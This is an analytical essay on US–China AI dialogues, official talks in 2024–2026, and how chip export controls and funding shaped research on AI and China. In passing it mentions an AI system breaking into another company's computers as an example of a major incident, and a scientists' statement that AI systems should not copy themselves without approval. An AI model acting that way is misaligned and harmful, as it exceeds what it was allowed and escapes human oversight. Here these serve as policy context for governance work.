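A public statement can persuade people who did not attend the dialogue, and outsiders can compare it with what governments do later. But participants have to be able to defend every sentence at home, which probably keeps out the most awkward subjects. Chip controls, for instance, divide the two governments more than almost any other AI issue, and American and Chinese scientists could hardly issue a joint statement about them without one side embarrassing its own government.

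### Choosing what to discuss

By 2024 researchers were studying the dialogues themselves. That year Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams asked which topics experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information. The risk can depend on how much detail the experts share. If an American scientist tells a Chinese colleague that her laboratory tests its models for knowledge of biological weapons, she reveals little and may encourage his laboratory to do the same. But giving him the test questions and correct answers may reveal part of the knowledge the test was meant to protect. Bucknall and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to joint technical research.

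Safety from leaks is only one reason to choose a topic. It also helps if the two countries already think alike, and Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, tried to find out where they do by comparing 44 documents from the two countries. They worked in three steps:

1. In April 2024 they collected national policies and company documents, mostly from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.
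2. Researchers who read both languages went through the originals line by line. They tagged each relevant passage with the risk it describes, the method of governance it proposes, or both, using a list of categories adapted from one by CSET.
3. For each category, two of the researchers separately judged whether the overlap between the countries was strong, moderate or weak. They settled disagreements by discussion.

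The overlap between the two countries' documents was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy, where it was weak. It was strong on transparency towards users. An American framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology treats information for users as a foundation of accountability, and a Chinese standard for generative AI requires providers to disclose certain facts about their models. The documents also overlapped considerably on the reliability of AI systems, consulting many kinds of stakeholders, and using AI to improve safety.

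There were about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, partly because the American company papers came only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The number of tagged passages was more even. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often two readers would have tagged a passage the same way, so it is hard to say how much the result depends on who did the reading. The first author also works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding topics the two sides could discuss.

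A bigger problem is that much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the paper came out, and the next month Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues reply that American policy has been more continuous than this suggests. Both presidents restricted chip sales, wanted influence over technical standards, and were willing to talk to China about a few critical matters. This is fair, but these similarities concern policy toward China. The study measured agreement about the risks of AI, and the American position on those risks had moved away from the documents the study used.

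Agreement between documents is also an imperfect guide to what is worth discussing. Each country can make its chatbots more transparent to users on its own. Talks matter most when a failure in one country could hurt the other, or when neither wants to act alone, and counting similar passages doesn't identify those cases. Similar words can express different aims, as with the Chinese word *anquan*. Kimmel sees the same problem in Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI, which could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology.

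### What negotiators and safety experts expected

Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official talks, some of them taken from Siddiqui and colleagues' paper. Seven of the people were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in Track II talks or AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on it, and on value, meaning how much it mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

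Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which both countries depend on. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

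When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- the danger that current or near-future models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- controls that stop models from giving dangerous biological help
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The first three topics are nearly the same. For example, all three cover a terrorist asking a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. Kimmel thinks these topics did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments want much the same thing.

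The poll is small, and he found the participants through his own contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by about 0.14, which could matter for topics that only just passed the halfway mark. The negotiators were also all American, so their ratings describe what Americans think China would accept. Edelman provides a little evidence of Chinese views, reporting that Chinese participants in his dialogue themselves raised the danger of bioterrorists using AI.

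The former officials had good reasons for pessimism. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Their agreements with China had also disappointed them. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking prohibited only theft done "with the intent" of helping companies compete, and neither country trusted the other to judge its intentions. People in Track II talks have less experience of such failures because nobody expects them to enforce anything. They may be right about which dangers matter but too hopeful about what a government can promise.

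Kimmel's own view is closer to the negotiators'. He thinks treaties are unlikely soon, and criticises Plan A, a proposal in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He points out that China appears to be building up its nuclear forces to match America's instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and may do the same in AI. He would start with a working group that shares basic information about one or two dangers, and add harder subjects if that goes well.

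### The official talks

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on the risks of AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came mainly to discuss the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never met again in that format.

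Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on an agenda or goals. Neither Hass nor Edelman took part in the meeting, and better preparation might not have been enough. The United States had introduced its main chip controls 19 months earlier and wanted to discuss AI without discussing them. No agenda could have suited both governments unless one of them gave way on whether to discuss the controls.

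In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first agreement between the two presidents on a military use of AI. It does not stop either country from using AI to analyse radar data or recommend targets, so a person could still make the final decision based on a machine's mistaken warning.

Official talks on AI then stopped for more than a year. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration dealt with China largely through the Treasury, and trade took up most of the agenda. The unofficial dialogues continued, and the Shanghai meeting of scientists took place during this period.

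Trump and Xi announced in Beijing in May 2026 that official talks on AI would resume. Hass thought the timing mattered because the two presidents already knew they would meet again in September and would want something to show by then. The two countries' trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that during that round they held what the ministry's spokesman called their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. Officials had already met for AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva two years before.

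Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng chaired the September dialogue. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) says their teams discussed AI's risks and public benefits and agreed on a special channel for reporting major incidents. Trump and Xi endorsed the channel at their summit that week, and the White House said the next dialogue would take place by November.

Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused, as the two militaries' crisis line did in 2023. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States that year, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on that line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Governments would also have to decide what counts as a major incident. A laboratory whose system has broken into another company's computers may not want its own government to know, let alone a foreign one.

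In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argued that the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is more demanding, since two countries can exchange testing methods without requiring any company to use them.

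The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Published Chinese accounts describe a more general principle. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary contains a similar phrase but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

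Trump's own remarks make the summit harder to interpret. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations on AI. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, but no written statement confirms this.

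United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that negotiators were preparing it as part of the trade consultations. Whether the meeting took place remains unconfirmed, and neither side is known to have announced a result.

### Did unofficial talks lead to official ones?

Supporters of Track II can point to several official steps that followed unofficial talks on the same subject, but each step has at least one other plausible explanation.

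| Official step | Earlier unofficial talk | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold AI talks, November 2023 | Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, discussed AI with Xi in July 2023 | ChatGPT had made AI a pressing subject for both governments |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua had discussed AI and national security since about 2019 | The United States had already adopted this rule for its own weapons in 2022 |
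| Incident channel, September 2026 | The Venice statement of 2024 called for ways to report incidents | A run of AI security failures in 2026; crisis hotlines are a Cold War idea |

Kissinger's visit is the most plausible case of direct influence, because he spoke to Xi, who would make the decision. Siddiqui and colleagues count the visit as Track II diplomacy, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary meeting can do, because very few retired officials can meet with Xi.

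The nuclear statement is harder to credit to people outside government. The American government needed no persuading, since it had promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. By November 2024, China had become willing to say the same. Chinese participants in Track II talks may have helped bring this about by telling their government that the Americans were serious. They would have done so in private, so the public record cannot show whether they did.

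The scientists' Beijing statement of March 2024 said that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval. TC260 had published a standard with a similar warning at the end of February, before the scientists met, so the statement cannot have been the source of that warning. Chinese experts could have raised the idea with both groups, or both could have taken it from the same research.

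Unofficial talks aren't enough to produce official ones. The unofficial dialogues continued between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the September 2026 round, but the governments held no AI talks of their own in that period. Officials returned to the subject soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. Hass said that summer that cyber threats and attacks on critical infrastructure were the issues driving both sides. A sudden shared danger explains the timing of the May announcement much better than seven years of unofficial discussion does.

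Experts may have had more influence over what officials discussed once the officials had decided to talk. Participants in unofficial dialogues were familiar with testing models before release well before Bessent put it on the agenda, but so were every leading AI company and the British and American governments, which were already doing it. To show that the idea came from a Track II meeting, a historian would want a distinctive proposal that appeared in the unofficial talks before the official text, or an official who said he found it there. Nobody has yet produced either for a US–China agreement on AI.

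Kimmel's advice to governments also suggests that the connection is weak. He wants them to tell experts which gaps in their knowledge need filling and to get closer to the Track II dialogues, which they would hardly need to do if ideas already reached them easily. As an easy first step, he proposes that Washington ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it did in 2026 when setting up a board of trade with China. Edelman doesn't think Track II can have better access than official talks, and hopes only that it gives governments better ideas than they would otherwise have.

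### Objections to talking

Sceptics object that the people at these meetings can't commit their governments to anything. Edelman agrees, but says this is why they can explore ideas that would be dangerous for a diplomat to mention. His reply works for Americans, who can usually contradict their government without much risk, but Chinese participants have less freedom to do so. If they repeat the official position, the Americans learn little, and if they depart from it, the Americans can't easily tell whether they are hearing a private opinion or a message that someone in Beijing has approved.

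American hawks have a different worry, mainly about official talks. They argue that China gains by drawing out negotiations, since it can look responsible and delay binding rules while giving up very little. Kimmel largely accepts this and adds that American officials may also want to talk and do nothing. But he thinks some dangers threaten both countries whatever their motives. A Chinese official who attends only for appearances may still learn that a new model can help terrorists, and his government would have its own reasons to act on that.

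Responding to the complaint that Beijing will use AI talks to attack chip controls, Kimmel says the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels and should keep them there. The September dialogue made this harder because negotiators held it inside the economic channel. The two men who chaired it also handle trade, and Bessent's department helped write the November rule on renting chips abroad. Chinese officials who want to protest against that rule at the next AI meeting will therefore be speaking to people responsible for it.

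## Did government policy decide which questions seemed tractable?

Researchers have little say over when governments talk or what they ban, but they choose which of those decisions to study. Many consider a question's tractability, meaning how likely more work on it is to change what happens. If American policy made some questions about China more tractable and others less so, that could explain much of the change in the field since 2018.

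### What makes a question tractable

Effective altruists, who provide much of the field's money and staff, usually weigh a problem's tractability alongside its importance (how much good a solution would do) and its neglectedness (how few people already work on it). One formal definition of tractability is the share of a problem that extra work would solve, divided by the proportional increase in resources. For example, if doubling the number of people who study chip smuggling would solve 5 per cent of the problem, its tractability is 5 per cent divided by 100 per cent, or 0.05.

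Nobody can calculate how tractable a real policy question is. In practice, tractability depends on whether researchers can find a useful answer and whether anyone with power would act on it. Better data or more capable AI models to experiment on make answers easier to find. Officials are more likely to act on an answer if they have just written a rule and have to keep it working.

A question can be important without being tractable. Preventing a war over Taiwan matters enormously, but another paper on AI may do little to prevent one. Questions can also be fashionable, because many people discuss them, or fundable, because somebody will pay for answers. After October 2022, questions about chip controls became fashionable, fundable and probably more tractable at about the same time, so a rise in the number of papers on chips doesn't show that researchers expected to have more influence.

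If American policy on the rivalry with China changed which questions researchers thought they could affect, new research should tend to follow new policy, and researchers should mention the influence they hoped to have when they explain what they chose to study. Those who cared least about Washington's attention should have changed their questions least.

### Demand from officials

When CSET opened in February 2019, its founding director, Jason Matheny, said there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", according to Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024). A few months later Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, testified to a commission Congress had created to look for risks in America's dealings with China. The commissioners sent her questions in advance. She told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on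 the new 30-person research group in DC*, that the questions closely matched reports her colleagues were already drafting, so she took her answers from the drafts.

The commission can't have prompted the drafts, because they came first. But CSET had set out to write for officials. Toner told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that CSET concentrates on what will be relevant and useful to policymakers and other decision-makers. Few researchers have said as directly that official interest affects the choice of questions.

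Officials did not necessarily dictate the answers. Toner mainly wanted the commissioners to stop thinking of AI as equipment that the United States could keep within its borders. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence and checking whether it still made sense.

The chip controls of 2022 created a more specific demand for analysis. A partial disclosure in September caused confusion, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explained the full rule that followed in October. That analysis and the later studies of the rule's loopholes were possible only once the rule existed.

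Officials also gave researchers a regular chance to influence the controls. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), which interviewed 33 former Biden officials, reports that the administration decided against fixed limits and planned to update the controls every year. An analyst who found a loophole could therefore hope that officials would close it at the next update. Few questions about AI and China had offered such a quick route from a finding to a decision.

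Under Trump, it became harder to predict how officials would respond to research. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, complains that his administration had given China "a bridge between their short term constraints and the long term goal" of making its own AI chips. Yet on 29 August 2025 the same administration issued a rule that required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship chipmaking equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. Technical advice on equipment might still have had an effect while the White House was bargaining over chips.

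CSET kept working on chip controls that year, which suggests that policy alone did not decide what researchers studied. CSET notes on its website that a Bloomberg article on a bipartisan bill to restrict chip exports used one of its explainers, so Congress could replace some of the demand that no longer came from the White House. Official demand is the best-supported of the possible causes, though mainly for questions about how a particular rule works.

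### Money

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, the largest grant it had made until then. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. The Hewlett Foundation gave another $2 million for work on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*, 2019). By its own count, CSET soon had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. GovAI, by comparison, had 17 researchers in 2025.

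The founding grant came nearly four years before the main chip controls, so the controls can't explain it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), the funder expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent as the technology advanced, and it wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. It was therefore responding to expected rather than existing policy.

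Open Philanthropy thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make arms races and accidents much more dangerous. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and provoke harmful regulation. It did not ask for a tougher line on China, and the grant page does not mention chips or export controls.

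One of CSET's goals was to assess technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", which in 2019 meant China above all. An institution with this goal would have studied China even if its funder had no view on the U.S.–China rivalry, because American officials had already made China a priority.

Funding does not always determine what researchers ask. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay on a UC San Diego website, divides researchers into two groups by who funds them. Foundations concerned with safety pay for unofficial dialogues with China, while government contracts and donors close to the defence sector pay for the think tanks that influence Congress. CSET does not fit this division. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which the essay lists among the safety donors, but its chip research influenced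 the White House.

There is strong evidence that philanthropic money made a large body of research on AI and China possible. The evidence that American policy directed the money is weaker, and rests mostly on what Open Philanthropy expected officials to need.

### Careers in government

CSET also aimed to train people for important policy jobs, and several of its staff soon got such jobs. Matheny went to the White House in 2021 to coordinate technology and national security policy. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to CSET. Ben Buchanan, an early faculty fellow, became a White House adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cites Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip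 exports.

Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. In August 2021, after he had gone to the White House, it still made the $38.9 million grant. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) describes the grant as particularly for work on security and AI.

Such appointments could make chip research look more tractable to the researchers who stayed behind. A researcher writing about lithography machines in 2021 knew that a former colleague at the National Security Council might read the work. A student choosing a thesis could see that the subject led to jobs. Both effects are plausible, but neither researchers nor students have said much publicly about whether they occurred.

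The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Matheny had run the intelligence community's research agency before he founded CSET, so he might have reached the White House anyway. People who studied chips and never got a government job don't appear in accounts of the policy. The appointments are much better evidence that researchers took their ideas into government than that the prospect of a job changed what they studied.

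In his 2025 Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra said Biden's agreements with allies on chipmaking equipment "did not go far enough or quickly enough" to prevent stockpiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. By then he had worked on the controls at a think tank, in government and at a company.

### Access to China and Chinese colleagues

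Rivalry can also discourage research by making China harder to study. When Wiblin and Harris interviewed Toner in 2019, they discussed whether someone could become a China expert and still get an American security clearance, which suggests that some people planning careers in the field saw a conflict between the two. Toner had spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI before she helped set up CSET, so time in China did not rule out a think-tank career.

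*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, says the United States has since blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, making it harder for them to attend international conferences. No leading Chinese AI company attended the 2025 meeting in Singapore where researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety. The blacklists may have contributed, but the companies could also have stayed away for their own reasons.

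Access to people is of limited use without trust. China Focus points out that many Chinese institutions are close to the state, and that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or an official one. This affects tractability because American officials can dismiss a joint paper if they suspect that the Chinese contributions were dictated by Beijing.

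Yet joint work continued after the US government turned against international AI governance in 2025. In January 2026, Brookings and Tsinghua University updated a glossary that defines AI terms for both countries. They had held 12 rounds of dialogue by then, with nearly 40 experts in all. The International Dialogues on AI Safety held a fifth meeting, in London. In March 2026, staff of the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI.

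China Focus concludes that research cooperation intensified. Its examples show that cooperation survived, but it doesn't compare the number of joint projects before and after 2025, and a list of meetings can't show who decided not to attend. There is little public evidence that researchers dropped a question about China because of a visa, a clearance or a blacklist, so access is the least supported of the proposed causes.

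### The vocabulary of 2025

The official language of AI policy changed quickly after Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's had already become the AI Security Institute. In December the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

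China Focus infers a lot from these names, arguing that "safety" suggests a danger both countries share, whereas "security" suggests an advantage that one country wants to protect. The argument fits the British name better than the American one, which contains neither word. An institute can also change its name while its staff keep testing the same models.

Researchers who reword a proposal to please officials might end up answering a different question. MIRI's agenda, which includes a question about ensuring the American lead, is a possible example. But Barnett and Scher published it in May 2025, before the American institute changed its name and the White House released its plan. The language of rivalry was already common in the field by then.

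Toner thinks the problem is older. She told 80,000 Hours that "China bad" had been one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a proposal that would hurt China could win support without a clear goal. The justification for the chip controls then kept changing. Officials first cited military uses and human rights abuses, although drones don't carry data-centre chips and face recognition doesn't need a large cluster of them. Later they cited the need to prevent China from building very advanced AI. By 2025 David Sacks was defining success as a larger American share of the chip market.

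Some research became less useful as officials' questions changed. A year-long study of whether the export controls slowed Chinese surveillance, for example, would not have answered their new questions about Nvidia's sales. There is good evidence that the wording changed, but little of it shows that the new wording changed what researchers studied.

### Whether researchers followed policy or made it

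The order of events does not support a simple story in which the government acted and researchers followed.

| Date | Government | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | The first Trump administration acts against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei | Dafoe asks briefly about restricting access to compute |
| 2019–20 | A congressional commission takes evidence on Chinese AI | CSET studies talent, data and compute, and proposes controls on chipmaking equipment |
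| 2021 | Former CSET staff join the White House; senior officials approve a technology strategy in the summer; an initial plan for the controls is ready late in the year | Khan of CSET testifies to the Senate |
| 2022 | The controls take effect in October | CSIS and others analyse them |
| 2023 | BIS tightens the controls | Grunewald and Aird study chip smuggling |

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra explains China's desire to make its own technology by pointing to the actions against ZTE and Huawei, when, he says, "the shot was fired." By the time CSET opened, the American government had already used a Chinese company's dependence on foreign technology against it, so researchers who looked for other chokepoints could reasonably expect Washington to be interested.

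CSET's research then influenced the government. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that many of Biden's main technology advisers had developed their thinking at institutes such as CSET, which had been working on proposals for export controls since the first Trump administration. When critics objected that China would make its own chips, CSET's research supported the reply that China lacked the expertise to build the chipmaking machines it would need.

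However, the researchers' ideas were not enough to produce the policy. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy thought China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared much of their caution. Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard. Biden eventually sided with the National Security Council, and one official said China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan "enabled us to pull the trigger".

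Officials also went further than CSET's early research, which Toner said had concentrated on manufacturing equipment, and restricted the chips as well.

The Carnegie account relies mainly on former officials and warns that they may exaggerate their own importance. But officials who wanted credit for the policy had little reason to attribute their thinking to a think tank, which makes the attribution fairly credible.

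Toner's account of why CSET chose to study equipment is the best explanation a researcher has given for choosing a question. She said that anyone considering an export control should ask what the other country would do instead. A country that can't buy American light bulbs will buy them elsewhere, but it has no substitute for the most advanced lithography machines.

This is an argument about tractability, but it depends on the supply chain rather than on who is president. She gave it six years later, when the controls had become controversial and a technical explanation was easier to defend. It also leaves out that a chokepoint gives a researcher little chance of influence unless some government is prepared to use it, and the action against ZTE had suggested that the American government was.

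### Explanations that need no American policy

Chips might have become a major subject even without government controls, because AI systems improved as developers used more computing power. This reasoning also motivated officials. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the National Security Council's technology staff thought that AI capability rose exponentially with compute, so even small early restrictions would have large effects later. The same trend could have led officials to restrict chips and researchers to study them independently.

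Better AI also made concrete research possible. In an interview that CSET published, Toner said that researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but can now often do concrete work on fairly advanced systems. She attributes the general move away from abstract questions to what researchers can find out, and doesn't mention what US policymakers want to know.

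American policy best explains why so many later questions were about keeping chips from China. The growing importance of compute doesn't explain the focus on one country, because a researcher who thought compute was dangerous in anyone's hands could have studied how to monitor every large data centre, as some did. Even The Cairo Review, which is very critical of this research, describes the field's early concern as the misuse of AI by anybody, including terrorists.

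The study of Chinese AI regulation, by contrast, arose from China's own policy. China began to regulate algorithms before the US chip controls, so specialists who read Chinese would have had new laws to explain regardless of US policy. Rivalry probably gave them more readers.

### The charge against the advocates of compute governance

The Cairo Review argues that the influence ran the other way, from research to policy. People worried about dangerous AI, it says, helped produce the rivalry that now makes AI more dangerous. In its account, the idea of controlling AI through compute began among researchers, including Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, who wanted to prevent misuse in general, and in 2021 and 2022 it became a way to hold back China. The Cairo Review traces part of the connection through Open Philanthropy's money, CSET's former staff and their influence on Jake Sullivan.

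It presents Dario Amodei as an example. In 2017 he warned that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". It describes him as a firm supporter of winning that race eight years later. Amodei had started an AI company in the meantime and Chinese AI had improved greatly, so government policy is only one of several possible reasons for the change.

The essay estimates that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. It warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. It also argues that the controls rule out an international system for AI safety, because China would have to be part of one. It proposes direct talks on AGI, in which the United States might build confidence by loosening controls on chips used to run models.

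Much of the essay's history is accurate. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, and former officials confirm that people from CSET had a large part in the controls. But the change of target came earlier than the essay suggests, since Khan and Flynn were already writing about China's dependence on foreign chips in 2020. Open Philanthropy may have contributed to the pursuit of superiority, but it probably didn't intend to, because it had warned against that pursuit when it made the founding grant.

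The essay also claims that nobody tried to bring together a broader group of people who understood China's economy and the supply chain, which is only partly fair. The Treasury argued inside the government that China would develop its own chips, which is one of the essay's main objections. But the administration worked on the controls in relative secrecy, so outside specialists had little chance to make the same argument.

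The people the essay criticises have not publicly replied to it by name, but several have defended the policy. Buchanan said in April 2025 that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power and "should be careful where we send this" (Combs, 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). He gave the answer quoted in that headline in response to the complaint about industry's losses. His argument explains why a country might want to protect an advantage, but it doesn't address the danger that its rival will feel threatened.

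Toner came closer to answering that objection. She said that China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut it off, and that the action against ZTE confirmed this. She said equipment controls added very little hostility, while the effect of chip controls was more debatable. She also said that China had not retaliated much at first. That was true of the first years, but not of autumn 2025, when Beijing announced its controls on rare earths.

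Later events count against the essay's strongest claim, that the controls rule out any agreement on safety. Joint research continued, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents with most of the controls still in place. The milder claim, that the controls make agreement harder, has better support. The controls had already hindered the talks in Geneva in 2024, and Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

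### Agendas that Washington had not requested

Some researchers studied international limits on AI in 2025 even though the White House was rejecting global governance of AI. Even in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on the subject. Barnett and Scher asked how to arrange an international halt, and Baker and colleagues designed ways to verify an agreement that neither the United States nor China had proposed. GovAI did a good deal of work on American policy without making China a main line of research.

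These cases show that official demand affected the details of research but did not set the goals of the whole field. Barnett and Scher wanted a halt that Washington opposed, but many of their questions were about export controls that Washington had created, because a government could use the same controls to enforce a halt.

Some researchers may also work on an unpopular question because they expect it to become tractable later. China Focus gives this reason for continuing joint research, arguing that a shared vocabulary and working relationships will be ready when political conditions change. The reason is sensible, but it makes it harder to test whether policy decided which questions seemed tractable. Almost any choice of question would fit that claim if present demand explains work on popular questions and expected future demand explains work on unpopular ones.

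### The return of official talks

The revival of talks in 2026 is a fairer test because official demand changed quickly. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue Biden's AI dialogue with China, but that they seemed uninterested until Anthropic announced Mythos. Within six months, the two governments had agreed to hold talks and set up an incident channel. If policy determines what researchers consider tractable, more of them should now be studying what counts as an incident, how to report one, and which testing methods the two countries could exchange.

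There are some early signs that government policy decided which questions seemed tractable. Kimmel's poll of former negotiators and Abiri's article on the next official dialogue both responded to talks that were no longer hypothetical. But Kimmel borrowed some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, and researchers had prepared much of the material before the Trump administration showed any interest.

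It is too early to expect larger studies. Siddiqui and colleagues began their work in April 2024 and published it in 2025, so a comparable project started after the September summit would probably appear in late 2027. The November rule on renting chips abroad also created new demand for research on export controls, which may keep some researchers from changing subjects.

Mythos also complicates the test, because it alarmed researchers as well as officials. A scientist who began work on incident reporting in the summer of 2026 may have been reacting to the model rather than the talks. Stronger evidence would come from researchers who had spent years on chips, moved to incident reporting after the summit, and said they did so because officials had started to ask about it.
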